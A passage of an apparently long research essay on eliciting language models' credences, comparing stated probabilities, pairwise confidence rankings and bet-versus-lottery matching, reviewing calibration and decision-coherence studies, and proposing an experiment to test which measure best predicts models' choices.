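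Temperature bands avoid both problems only if the agent is as willing to bet on temperatures as on the subject of the claim. Neth assumes this in the proof by applying one risk function to every event. Abdellaoui and colleagues found that it isn't always true, even when both bets are on temperatures. In their average fitted curves for students who could win real money, a bet on the distant temperature with a credence of 0.25 was worth as much as a bet on the Paris temperature with a credence of about 0.15. Using Paris temperatures to measure that credence would therefore have given a value about 0.10 too low.

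The temperature in De Bilt is probably close enough to rain in De Bilt. For an election or a mathematical conjecture, it's hard to say what would be close enough. One test is to place the opposite claim on the same scale. If a model matches a claim to temperature bands with probability 0.30 and its opposite to bands with probability 0.60, which add up to less than 1, it is less willing to bet on that subject than on the weather.

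### Asking which answer the model is surer of

As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published a test of exchangeable events on a language model, though it would be easy to miss one. The closest work compares a model's confidence in different answers, without bets or prizes.

Shrivastava, Kumar and Liang (2025), in *Language Models Prefer What They Know*, had five models from 2023 and 2024 answer multiple-choice questions from 14 tests. They then showed each model two of the questions with its own answers and asked which one it was more confident it had answered correctly. They compared each question with up to 15 others chosen at random. Treating each comparison like a game in a chess tournament, they used ranking methods such as the Elo rating to turn the results into scores.

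One reason to compare events with each other was that stated confidences were coarse. In earlier work, GPT-4 gave a confidence of 0.9 for half of its answers across 12 data sets. Comparisons can distinguish between answers with the same stated confidence.

To judge the scores, Shrivastava and colleagues let the model skip the questions it was least confident about and measured its accuracy on the rest, averaged over every possible number of skips. On this measure, comparisons beat stated confidence by an average of 3.5 percentage points. The gain was 6.1 points for Llama 3.1 405B but only 1.1 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Having GPT-4o reason before each comparison made its results slightly worse, partly because it sometimes invented evidence and became confident in both answers.

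Comparisons don't always outperform stated confidence. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) used models to judge whether two online accounts belonged to the same person. In one of its tests, where 90% of accepted matches had to be right, ranking the proposed matches by comparison found 3.6% of the true matches, while using stated confidence found 8.7%.

Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) also found mixed results when they tested GPT-4.1-mini with both comparisons and stated confidence in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*. Before any extra training, comparisons separated right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence on four of six tests and worse on two. On grade-school maths problems, comparisons favoured the right answer 75% of the time and stated confidence did so 53% of the time. On a test of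 common misconceptions, the rates were 47% and 67% respectively. The model had a small order bias, choosing the first question 55% of the time.

Steyvers and colleagues then trained models on one task and tested them on the other. Training a model to state better confidences did not reliably improve its comparisons, nor did training it on comparisons reliably improve its stated confidences. They conclude that the models learn the two tasks separately and don't base both answers on a single signal of uncertainty. If so, a model might have one credence when it compares and another when it states a number. But the training may only have taught each model how to answer in one format, so the result is weak evidence about whether the model had one credence or several before training.

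### From an order to a credence

Ranking scores can't be credences by themselves. In the Bradley–Terry model, a standard ranking method that *Who can we trust?* (2026) applies to models' judgments, the chance that item i beats item j is

σ(sᵢ − sⱼ),

where sᵢ and sⱼ are the scores. Adding 5 to every score changes nothing, so the comparisons can't show whether the model is confident in all of its answers or in none of them.

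Shrivastava and colleagues rescaled the scores so that the lowest became 0 and the highest became 1. The results look like probabilities, but even a model that was at least 90% sure of every answer would get a 0 for one of them. The figures in between also depend on the choice of scale, even when the model's comparisons are the same. If three answers have scores of −1, 0 and 2, rescaling gives the middle one 0.33. Replacing each score s with eˢ before rescaling, as Shrivastava and colleagues did for Bradley–Terry, gives it 0.09.

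The gaps between scores don't measure gaps in credence either. They depend on how consistently the model picks one answer over another, so when the model replies with a single token, halving the sampling temperature can double the gaps.

Some sets of choices don't give a consistent order. Shrivastava and colleagues found occasional circles, in which a model was more confident in A than in B, in B than in C, and in C than in A. Noise alone can produce circles even if every item has a single score. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) describes a way to estimate how many to expect in that case, so that a researcher can tell whether a model produces more.

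One possible anchor is accuracy. Steyvers and colleagues measured how often a model's repeated answers to a question agreed, then converted each level of agreement into the share of answers at that level that were right. Training GPT-4.1-mini on the converted figures instead of the raw ones reduced the average gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy by 0.27, but made no detectable difference to how well its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. A model's confidence can therefore rank its answers equally well even when the numbers are far off. But an accuracy anchor measures how often a model is right, not how confident it is, so if a model is 95% sure of answers that are right 70% of the time, the anchor gives 0.70.

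To get credences, the researcher could ask the model to choose between bets instead of asking about its confidence, and add events of known credence to the tournament. In the De Bilt example, "below 7.6 °C", "below 10.0 °C" and "below 12.4 °C" would mark credences of 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4. A claim that ranks between the first two would have a credence between 1/4 and 1/2, provided the model is as willing to bet on the claim's subject as on the weather. Die rolls could mark more points without any splitting, but if the model avoids bets with unknown chances, every other claim would rank too low against them.

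## Whether choices avoid the faults of stated numbers

Measuring a matching probability can take hundreds of replies, while getting a stated probability takes one. The extra work is worthwhile only if choices avoid faults that stated probabilities have.

### What goes wrong with stated probabilities

One fault of stated numbers is crowding near the top of the scale. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, asked models to answer exam questions and rate their confidence from 0 to 100. On the multiple-choice test MMLU-Pro, Google's Gemma 4 31B rated its confidence at 100 more than 98% of the time, although all four models in that comparison got fewer than half of the questions right. Its ratings varied enough to analyse on a scale of ten labelled steps, so the crowding depended on the format.

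Stated confidence is also often far too high. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. Average stated confidence ranged from 51% for GPT-5-nano to 94% for a reasoning version of Qwen3-Next. The calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy after grouping answers by confidence, ranged from 47 to 85 percentage points.

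The errors are smaller for forecasts. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) used 300 prediction-market questions and found calibration errors from 12 points for Claude Opus 4.5 to 39.5 points for GPT-5.2 at a very high reasoning setting. Only Claude Opus 4.5 did better than giving every event the base rate of 40%. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found that models were overconfident on hard tests and substantially underconfident on easy ones, so no fixed discount would correct these errors.

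Wording also affects the stated probability, at least for some models. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* compared simply asking for a probability with also telling the model that its answer would be scored by its squared error. The change of wording shifted the answers of GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 about as much as asking the same question twice did, but it shifted Llama 4 Scout's answers much more.

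Round numbers also hide differences in how sure the model is. GPT-4 gave a confidence of 0.9 for half of its answers, so nobody could tell from those figures which of these answers it was more confident in.

Kumaran's main result is about what the ratings track. The model first answered and rated its confidence. A separate prompt then showed it the answer again and let it either commit to the answer, which a fictitious user would then see, or reply "I don't know". The model wasn't told about this choice in the first stage.

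Kumaran used AUROC to measure how well the ratings predicted commitment and correctness. For correctness, AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. For commitment, it compares committed answers with withheld ones in the same way. Guessing gives 0.5. AUROC averaged 0.16 higher for commitment than for correctness across eight models and four tests. For confidence calculated from the answers' token probabilities, the average difference was indistinguishable from zero.

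A gap like this can arise even if the rating reflects only evidence about the answer. If a model commits whenever its rating is above 70, the rating predicts commitment perfectly, even if it predicts the truth poorly. Kumaran therefore removed the part of the ratings that token probabilities could explain, in four models that answered without reasoning. On the labelled scale, the remainder still predicted commitment (median AUROC 0.64) but predicted correctness only at about chance level (median 0.49). Kumaran concludes that stated confidence mostly reflects readiness to stand by an answer.

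This is less damaging to stated probabilities as measures of credence than it sounds, because a credence can be mistaken. A model that wrongly believes it knows a lot about opera will rate its answers about opera highly and commit to them, but that belief won't make the answers more accurate. So the remaining part of the ratings could be mistaken belief, or it could be a preference for standing by one's answers, which isn't a belief. The experiment can't separate the two.

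### Which faults a matching design removes

Matching removes the crowding that comes from a habit of writing "100". The researcher can offer lotteries at 0.95, 0.99 and 0.999 and see where the model switches from the bet to the lottery. The grid of lotteries has to extend that far, though, or the estimates will pile up at its ends, as they did in the experiment with worded chances.

The response curve also needs a different shape when p, the lottery's chance of winning, is near 1. With an indifference point of 0.98 and a noise scale of 0.10, the usual logistic curve predicts only a 55% chance that the model takes a lottery that is certain to win. Fitting the curve to the log odds of p works better. On that scale, the distance from 0.98 to 0.998 is about the same as the distance from 0.50 to 0.91, so the curve can rise well above 55% as p approaches 1.

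Matching can't remove overconfidence that is part of the belief. If a model really is 95% sure of answers that are right 20% of the time, a matching probability of 0.95 is a correct measurement. Matching helps only if the model states a higher probability than the credence it acts on.

When the model replies with a single letter, it writes no number to round. But asking for a stated probability many times and averaging the answers also removes much of the rounding. For example, a model that writes "30%" in 60% of its replies and "40%" in the rest has an average of 34%. Comparing a matching probability based on 500 choices with one stated number would therefore credit matching with an improvement that comes from repetition.

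Choices still depend on format. The matching probability can change with the order of the options, their labels and the way the prompt describes the lottery. Researchers can vary all of these and average the results, but they can do the same with the wording of a request for a number.

The bias toward a model's own answers that Kumaran found may also affect its bets. Having the model bet on the plain claim instead of "your answer is correct" should weaken this bias, though the model may still recognize the claim as the answer it would have given.

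### Anchoring on the number in the prompt

The model still has to read the lottery's probability, even though it doesn't have to write a number itself. People's estimates often move toward a number they have just seen, and the same could happen to a model that reads "35%" before it considers whether it will rain.

Suppose the model's credence is q, and reading p pulls it a fraction a of the way toward p. It then acts on (1 − a)q + ap. The lottery's advantage over the event bet is

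p − [(1 − a)q + ap] = (1 − a)(p − q).

For any a below 1, this has the same sign as p − q, so the model still switches at p = q and the pull doesn't bias the estimate. The pull does make the estimate less precise, because the two options look more alike. If the noise stays the same, the noise scale s grows by a factor of 1/(1 − a), for example from 0.10 to 0.125 when a = 0.2.

A pull toward any number other than the chance on offer does bias the switch point. If q is 0.30 and the model moves a fifth of the way toward 0.50, perhaps because the first lottery in the conversation had that chance, it will switch at 0.34. This is another reason to ask each question in a fresh context, where the only chance the model reads is the one on offer. The prompt shouldn't include worked examples with other chances either.

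If the model reasons before choosing, the researcher can check directly for anchoring in the probabilities it writes for rain. Without anchoring, their average should be the same whether the lottery offers a 10% or a 90% chance of winning.

Reasoning also gives the choices the same faults as stated probabilities. If the model always writes a probability for rain and compares it with p, the matching probability is the median of the numbers it writes. If it writes "100%" for nearly every event, it will also choose the bet over the lottery for nearly every event.

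If the matching probabilities for several hundred unrelated events cluster at round values such as 0.20, 0.25 and 0.30, the model is probably comparing the lottery's probability p with a number it has stated, either in the visible text or in reasoning the researcher can't see.

### Whether comparing reveals a credence or creates one

Some people use matching to measure their own credences. They imagine a choice between €10,000 if a claim is true and €10,000 if a die lands on a winning number, and change how many numbers win until they can't decide. Julia Galef recommends this in *The Scout Mindset* (2021) as the "equivalent bet test", which she adapted from a technique of Douglas Hubbard's.

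It is puzzling that the test helps, because it provides no new evidence about the claim. People who use it often don't reconsider the evidence and just notice which bet appeals to them more.

One explanation is that forming an opinion and putting a number on it are separate steps. Someone who has followed the news about a possible war already has a vague sense of how likely it is. If asked for a number, they have to search for one that fits. The test organizes the search by having them answer the same question about one number after another. On this account, the test helps put a number on an existing credence but can't make that credence more accurate.

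Another explanation is that the imagined money makes people more honest with themselves. A person who wants a claim to be true can let that wish raise the probability they state, but imagining a €10,000 prize gives them a reason to pick the likelier bet. This explanation applies poorly to language models, which don't get the money.

The first explanation assumes that the model already has an opinion to describe before the comparison begins. A model asked about rain in De Bilt for the first time may not have one. It has information about Dutch weather from its training, but it may combine that information into a view only when a prompt requires it, and different prompts may produce different views.

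Smolin and Wilder found evidence that reasoning creates part of the belief. For two models, they sampled 20 pieces of reasoning about each case and had the model continue each piece with answers to many questions. They used some of the answers to predict the others. The predictions were generally better, sometimes substantially, when both sets of answers followed the same piece of reasoning. But answers that followed different reasoning about the same case still had some predictive value, so the belief didn't depend entirely on which reasoning was sampled.

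A researcher could test whether choosing creates a credence too. In one set of conversations, the model simply states a probability for rain. In another, it first chooses between a bet on rain and a lottery that wins with probability p, and then states a probability for rain. If choosing only reveals a credence, the average stated probability should be the same in both sets, whatever p was. If it is higher after choices at p = 0.60 than after choices at p = 0.20, choosing has changed the credence it was supposed to measure. This test is easier to run on a model than on a person, because a person can't forget having made the choice.

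### One belief behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder also provide the most detailed evidence on whether stated probabilities and choices agree. They tested nine models, from Google's small Gemma 3 4B to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, on 500 cases in each of three fields. The models judged whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in a game of Werewolf was secretly a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would have the higher average outcome.

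For every case, each model answered 16 prompts. One asked for a probability, and two asked for a rating in five categories. The other 13 asked for a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to screen the patient. One of these gave no rule for deciding. The remaining 12 used three framings at four levels each. For example, all of the following should lead to the same decision:

- Screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 33.3%.
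- Missing a case is twice as costly as screening a healthy patient.
- Accept a bet that gains 2 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point if not.

Smolin and Wilder assumed that a single number z between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief, lies behind all 16 answers to a case. For each yes-or-no prompt, they fitted

log odds of "yes" = α + β × (log odds of z), with β positive.

The model is equally likely to answer either way when the log odds of z equal −α/β. If α is 1.39 and β is 2, that happens at z = 1/3. Each prompt has its own α and β, but each case has only one z.

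They then inferred z from some of a model's answers and predicted the rest. They scored the predictions by concordance, the share of pairs of cases that the predictions rank in the right order. Guessing gives 0.5. Capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and weaker ones much lower. Giving each case a second hidden number didn't improve the predictions. For the best models, the fitted relationships also worked for a framing or a field left out of the fitting.

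The earlier figure of over 90% for a single stated probability from the best models compares predictions based only on that probability with predictions based on all of the model's other answers. If the first had a concordance of 0.87 and the second 0.90, they would exceed the 0.50 expected from guessing by 0.37 and 0.40, giving a share of 92.5%.

This result supports asking a model for its probability directly, but it doesn't show that a matching probability would agree with a stated one. The models could accept a bet at the offered odds or decline and get nothing. Someone who dislikes losing points would decline some bets with a positive expected value, which may be why weaker models had higher thresholds when the decision was worded as a bet. Using a known-chance lottery with the same prize as the alternative would have removed that explanation.

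The stated probability also sets the scale of z. In the fitted model, the average probability a language model states for cases with a given z equals z. If a language model added ten points to every probability it wrote, z would be ten points too high. The analysis would show this only as decision thresholds that were too high in all three framings. Concordance depends only on the order of the cases, so it would not reveal the error.

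The prompts used thresholds of 5%, 10%, 20% and 33.3%, so few of the decisions depended on whether a model was 90% or 99% sure, the range where stated probabilities cluster.

The most important limitation is that the prompts told the model to give its reasoning first. When a prompt says to screen at 20% or above, the model is likely to write an estimate such as "about 15%" and compare it with the threshold, so agreement between its decisions and its stated probabilities isn't independent evidence. The agreement does show that capable models reach similar views of the same case each time and apply them sensibly, which a habit of writing plausible numbers wouldn't fully explain.

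*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) has the same limitation. It reports a correlation of 0.76 between the beliefs models stated and those inferred from their actions, but both came from the same 13,484 reasoning traces.

### Where statements and choices come apart

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* had language models state the probability of a disease in one context and, in a separate one, diagnose the disease, rule it out or defer. The researchers tested GPT-5 (with minimal and with high reasoning), DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four diagnostic tasks, each with 200 patients and five repetitions.

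The researchers made no assumption about how a model weighs missed diagnoses against false alarms. They used the test illustrated earlier with umbrellas, which checks whether decisions contain information that the stated probability leaves out. They also checked whether diagnoses shift in a consistent direction as the stated probability rises.

Every combination of model and task failed the first test. Adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the squared error in predicting the disease by 15% on average for Llama 4 Scout and by about 5% for DeepSeek R1 and for GPT-5 with high reasoning. On the second test, only Llama 4 Scout's decisions about children with fever showed a clear violation.

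Rounding could explain some of these failures. If a model writes "30%" for patients it thinks are 26% and 34% likely to be ill, and diagnoses only the second, its decisions reflect a difference that rounding removed from its stated probabilities. The failures persisted when the researchers recalibrated those probabilities, as we would expect, because recalibration still gives both patients the same number. Matching probabilities might pass where stated ones failed if they were measured finely enough to separate 0.26 from 0.34, but nobody seems to have tried this.

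Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, found much larger conflicts. They asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. They measured each model's confidence, then gave it $100 to bet at the market's probability. No model's bets agreed with its own confidence more than 79% of the time in any condition. The GPT models bet against their own confidence in most cases.

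Nearly all the models had passed a warm-up with a fair coin, in which a model should bet on heads if the market puts heads at 25%. Only Gemma 2 9B ever chose the wrong side. But this test is easy because both sides of the coin are equally likely, so a model can pass by always betting on the cheaper one.

On a real question, the model has to combine its belief with the market price. Suppose its credence in an event is 60% and the price implies 75%. "Yes" is overpriced, so the model should bet on "no". A model that bets on whichever outcome it gives the higher probability will bet on "yes", which the experiment counts as a bet against its own belief. The same habit would explain why each model's bets were so similar (a correlation of around 0.9) whether Pal and colleagues told it to maximize money or the logarithm of money.

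The market price is also evidence about the event. A model that gives the price more weight than its own estimate may move its credence from 60% to the market's 75%, which leaves it no reason to prefer either side of the bet. A matching design avoids both problems because the researcher sets the lottery's chance of winning, and that chance is not evidence about whether the event will happen.

The amount a model chooses to stake can indicate how likely its bet is to be right. In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025), a pilot study with an invented currency, models bet on whether other models had answered questions correctly. Bets of 40,000 coins or more were right about 99% of the time, and bets under 1,000 coins were right about 74% of the time. But a stake is another number the model writes, so it may have the same faults as a stated probability.

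### When models answer whatever the penalty

Wang, Zhou and colleagues had models choose between answering a question and abstaining. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost λ points, and abstaining earned nothing. With credence c in its answer, a model expects to gain c − (1 − c)λ by answering, so it should answer only if

c ≥ λ/(1 + λ).

Answering requires a credence of at least 0.50 when the penalty is 1, 0.91 when it is 10 and 0.99 when it is 100. The researchers varied the penalty, λ, from 0.1 to 100 and found that it made hardly any difference. Models almost never abstained, even when the prompt told them to use their confidence to decide.

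The table gives results for five of the ten models on Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over penalties of 10 and above. The scores are adjusted for the size of the penalty, and a model that always abstained would score zero.

| Model | Average stated confidence | Score from its own choices | Score if it had acted on its stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | −0.537 | −0.087 |
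| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | 76% | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 85% | −0.795 | −0.115 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 89% | −0.517 | −0.169 |

These choices would imply that GPT-5-nano was at least 99% sure of almost every answer, because it kept answering when the penalty was 100. They are a much worse guide here than its stated confidence, which averaged 51% and was itself far too high.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a model's decision to answer might match its real confidence better than it matches its stated confidence. But the penalty hardly affected the choices, so a habit of answering exam questions is a more likely explanation. The response curve is effectively flat and therefore has no indifference point.

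Kumaran's models did abstain, in 4% to 83% of cases depending on the model and the test. They had already written their answers and only had to decide whether to commit to them. This suggests that asking for the choice in a separate step helps. A matching design also separates the choice from the answer, but the model chooses between a bet and a lottery instead of between answering and abstaining.

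### Training a model to act on its stated probability

*Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, from October 2026, studies six small models labeled as having 2 to 12 billion parameters. The researchers combined each of 200 cases from 20 data sets with five pairs of costs and eight ways of describing the decision. With two repetitions, this made 16,000 decision prompts. For each prompt, the model had to give a probability as well as an action.

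This separates two errors. A model may change its probability when it learns the costs, even though the costs are not evidence about how likely the event is. It may also choose an action that doesn't follow from the probability it has just stated. The untrained models made both errors, although the decisions were simple.

Some difference between two stated probabilities is just noise. Suppose a single answer has a standard deviation of 0.05. The study compares one answer given with the decision to the average of five given earlier. Even if the costs have no effect on the model's belief, the average absolute difference will be about

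√(2/π) × √(0.05² + 0.05²/5) = 0.044.

Any comparison of stated and matching probabilities needs a similar baseline, or ordinary noise will look like disagreement.

The researchers then trained the models on their own earlier probabilities, each paired with the action that minimizes expected cost given that probability. The models became substantially more coherent, and in many cases the improvement carried over to subjects and descriptions not in the training data.

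This success makes agreement between a model's choices and its stated probabilities harder to interpret. The training teaches the model to act on whatever probability it states, so its choices will match its statements afterwards whether or not those statements expressed a credence before. If the developer of a frontier model has used similar training, close agreement may show only that the training worked. On the interpretationist view described earlier, though, the trained model now has that credence, because it acts on it.

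### Why the studies disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from the models. Most of the models Pal and colleagues tested date from 2024, and the training study used small ones. Smolin and Wilder found good agreement in newer, more capable models and poor agreement in weak ones. But capability can't explain all of the disagreement, since GPT-5-mini and Gemini-3-Flash still answered when they should have abstained.

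The two studies also score choices differently. Suppose a model accepts a two-to-one bet only when its credence is above 0.50, instead of 0.33. Smolin and Wilder fit a separate threshold to each prompt, so this model could get perfect concordance. Pal and colleagues compare each bet with the best one for the stated confidence, so they would count many of the same choices as errors. A model can get both results if its choices depend on a belief but its thresholds are wrong.

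The tasks also differed. Smolin and Wilder gave the model evidence about a patient or a player and asked for a decision about someone else. Wang, Zhou and colleagues asked it whether to attempt an exam question. Models have been trained to attempt such questions, and a model can act on its beliefs much more easily when no strong habit interferes.

Reasoning has an uneven effect. In the exam experiment, thinking reduced DeepSeek-V3.2's calibration error from 74 to 47 points but didn't lead it to abstain when it should have. In another of Pal and colleagues' tests, a user told the model that its answer was wrong. A consistent model would defend the answers it was confident in. When the researchers measured confidence by repeated sampling, asking open models to write a confidence percentage after their first answer improved their consistency by 0.19 on a scale from −1 to 1. Writing the number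 may have helped the models act on it. If so, the reasoning itself produces some of the agreement in experiments with visible reasoning.

### An experiment that could settle the question

None of these studies compares a stated probability with a matching probability for the same event. An experiment could do this with 300 forecasting questions that resolve after the models' training data ends, along with dice rolls and other events whose chances anyone can calculate. It should also include claims the models are likely to be very sure of, because stated probabilities for such claims cluster together.

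For every event and its opposite, the researcher would measure four values:

1. a stated probability without reasoning;
2. a stated probability after reasoning;
3. a matching probability from one-letter replies;
4. a matching probability from choices made after reasoning.

Measuring a matching probability takes 220 replies, with 11 values of p, the four forms of the question and five repetitions of each combination. If the noise scale is 0.10, the standard error of the matching probability is about 0.02. The stated probability should also be the average of 220 replies, so that neither method benefits from more repetition. The researcher can also report how well the average of five replies does, since most people would use that in practice. Each reply comes from a fresh context. When the model reasons before answering, the researcher keeps the reasoning and marks any probability in it.

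The first score is calibration against actual outcomes, measured by average squared error. This score alone can't show whether choices avoid the faults of stated numbers, because a faithful measurement of poorly calibrated credences would also score badly. *Confident at the moment of action* (2026) points out that a model can act consistently with its beliefs and still be badly calibrated, or be well calibrated and act incoherently.

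The second score is how far the values for an event and its opposite are from adding up to 1. A dislike of unknown chances would worsen the matching probability's score, so for some questions the researcher should also use sets of three events and correct for this dislike.

For the third score, which matters most, the researcher gives the model new choices and tests which of the four values predicts them best. The new choices shouldn't involve lotteries, which would favour the matching probability, or mention probabilities, which would favour the stated one. Two good tests are choosing which of two events to bet on and, with no mention of bets, deciding which of two forecasts to double-check. The model should make each choice once with reasoning and once without, because a value measured after reasoning may predict only reasoned choices.

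Suppose the model chooses between the events in 1,000 pairs. The stated probabilities predict 750 of the choices and the matching probabilities predict 800. If the matching probabilities alone are right for 100 pairs and the stated ones alone are right for 50, the difference is about four standard errors (50/√150 = 4.1). This figure overstates the certainty because the same events appear in several pairs, so the researcher should estimate the standard error by resampling events instead of pairs.

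If the matching probabilities from one-letter replies predict new choices better than the averaged stated probabilities do, the model's choices contain information about its credences that its stated probabilities lack, and the extra effort is justified. If the two do equally well, it makes sense to ask for the number several times and average the answers. If matching does better only when the model reasons before choosing, the researcher can check the marked texts to see whether the model was comparing p with a probability it had written. If it was, the researcher could take the median of the written probabilities and skip the lotteries.
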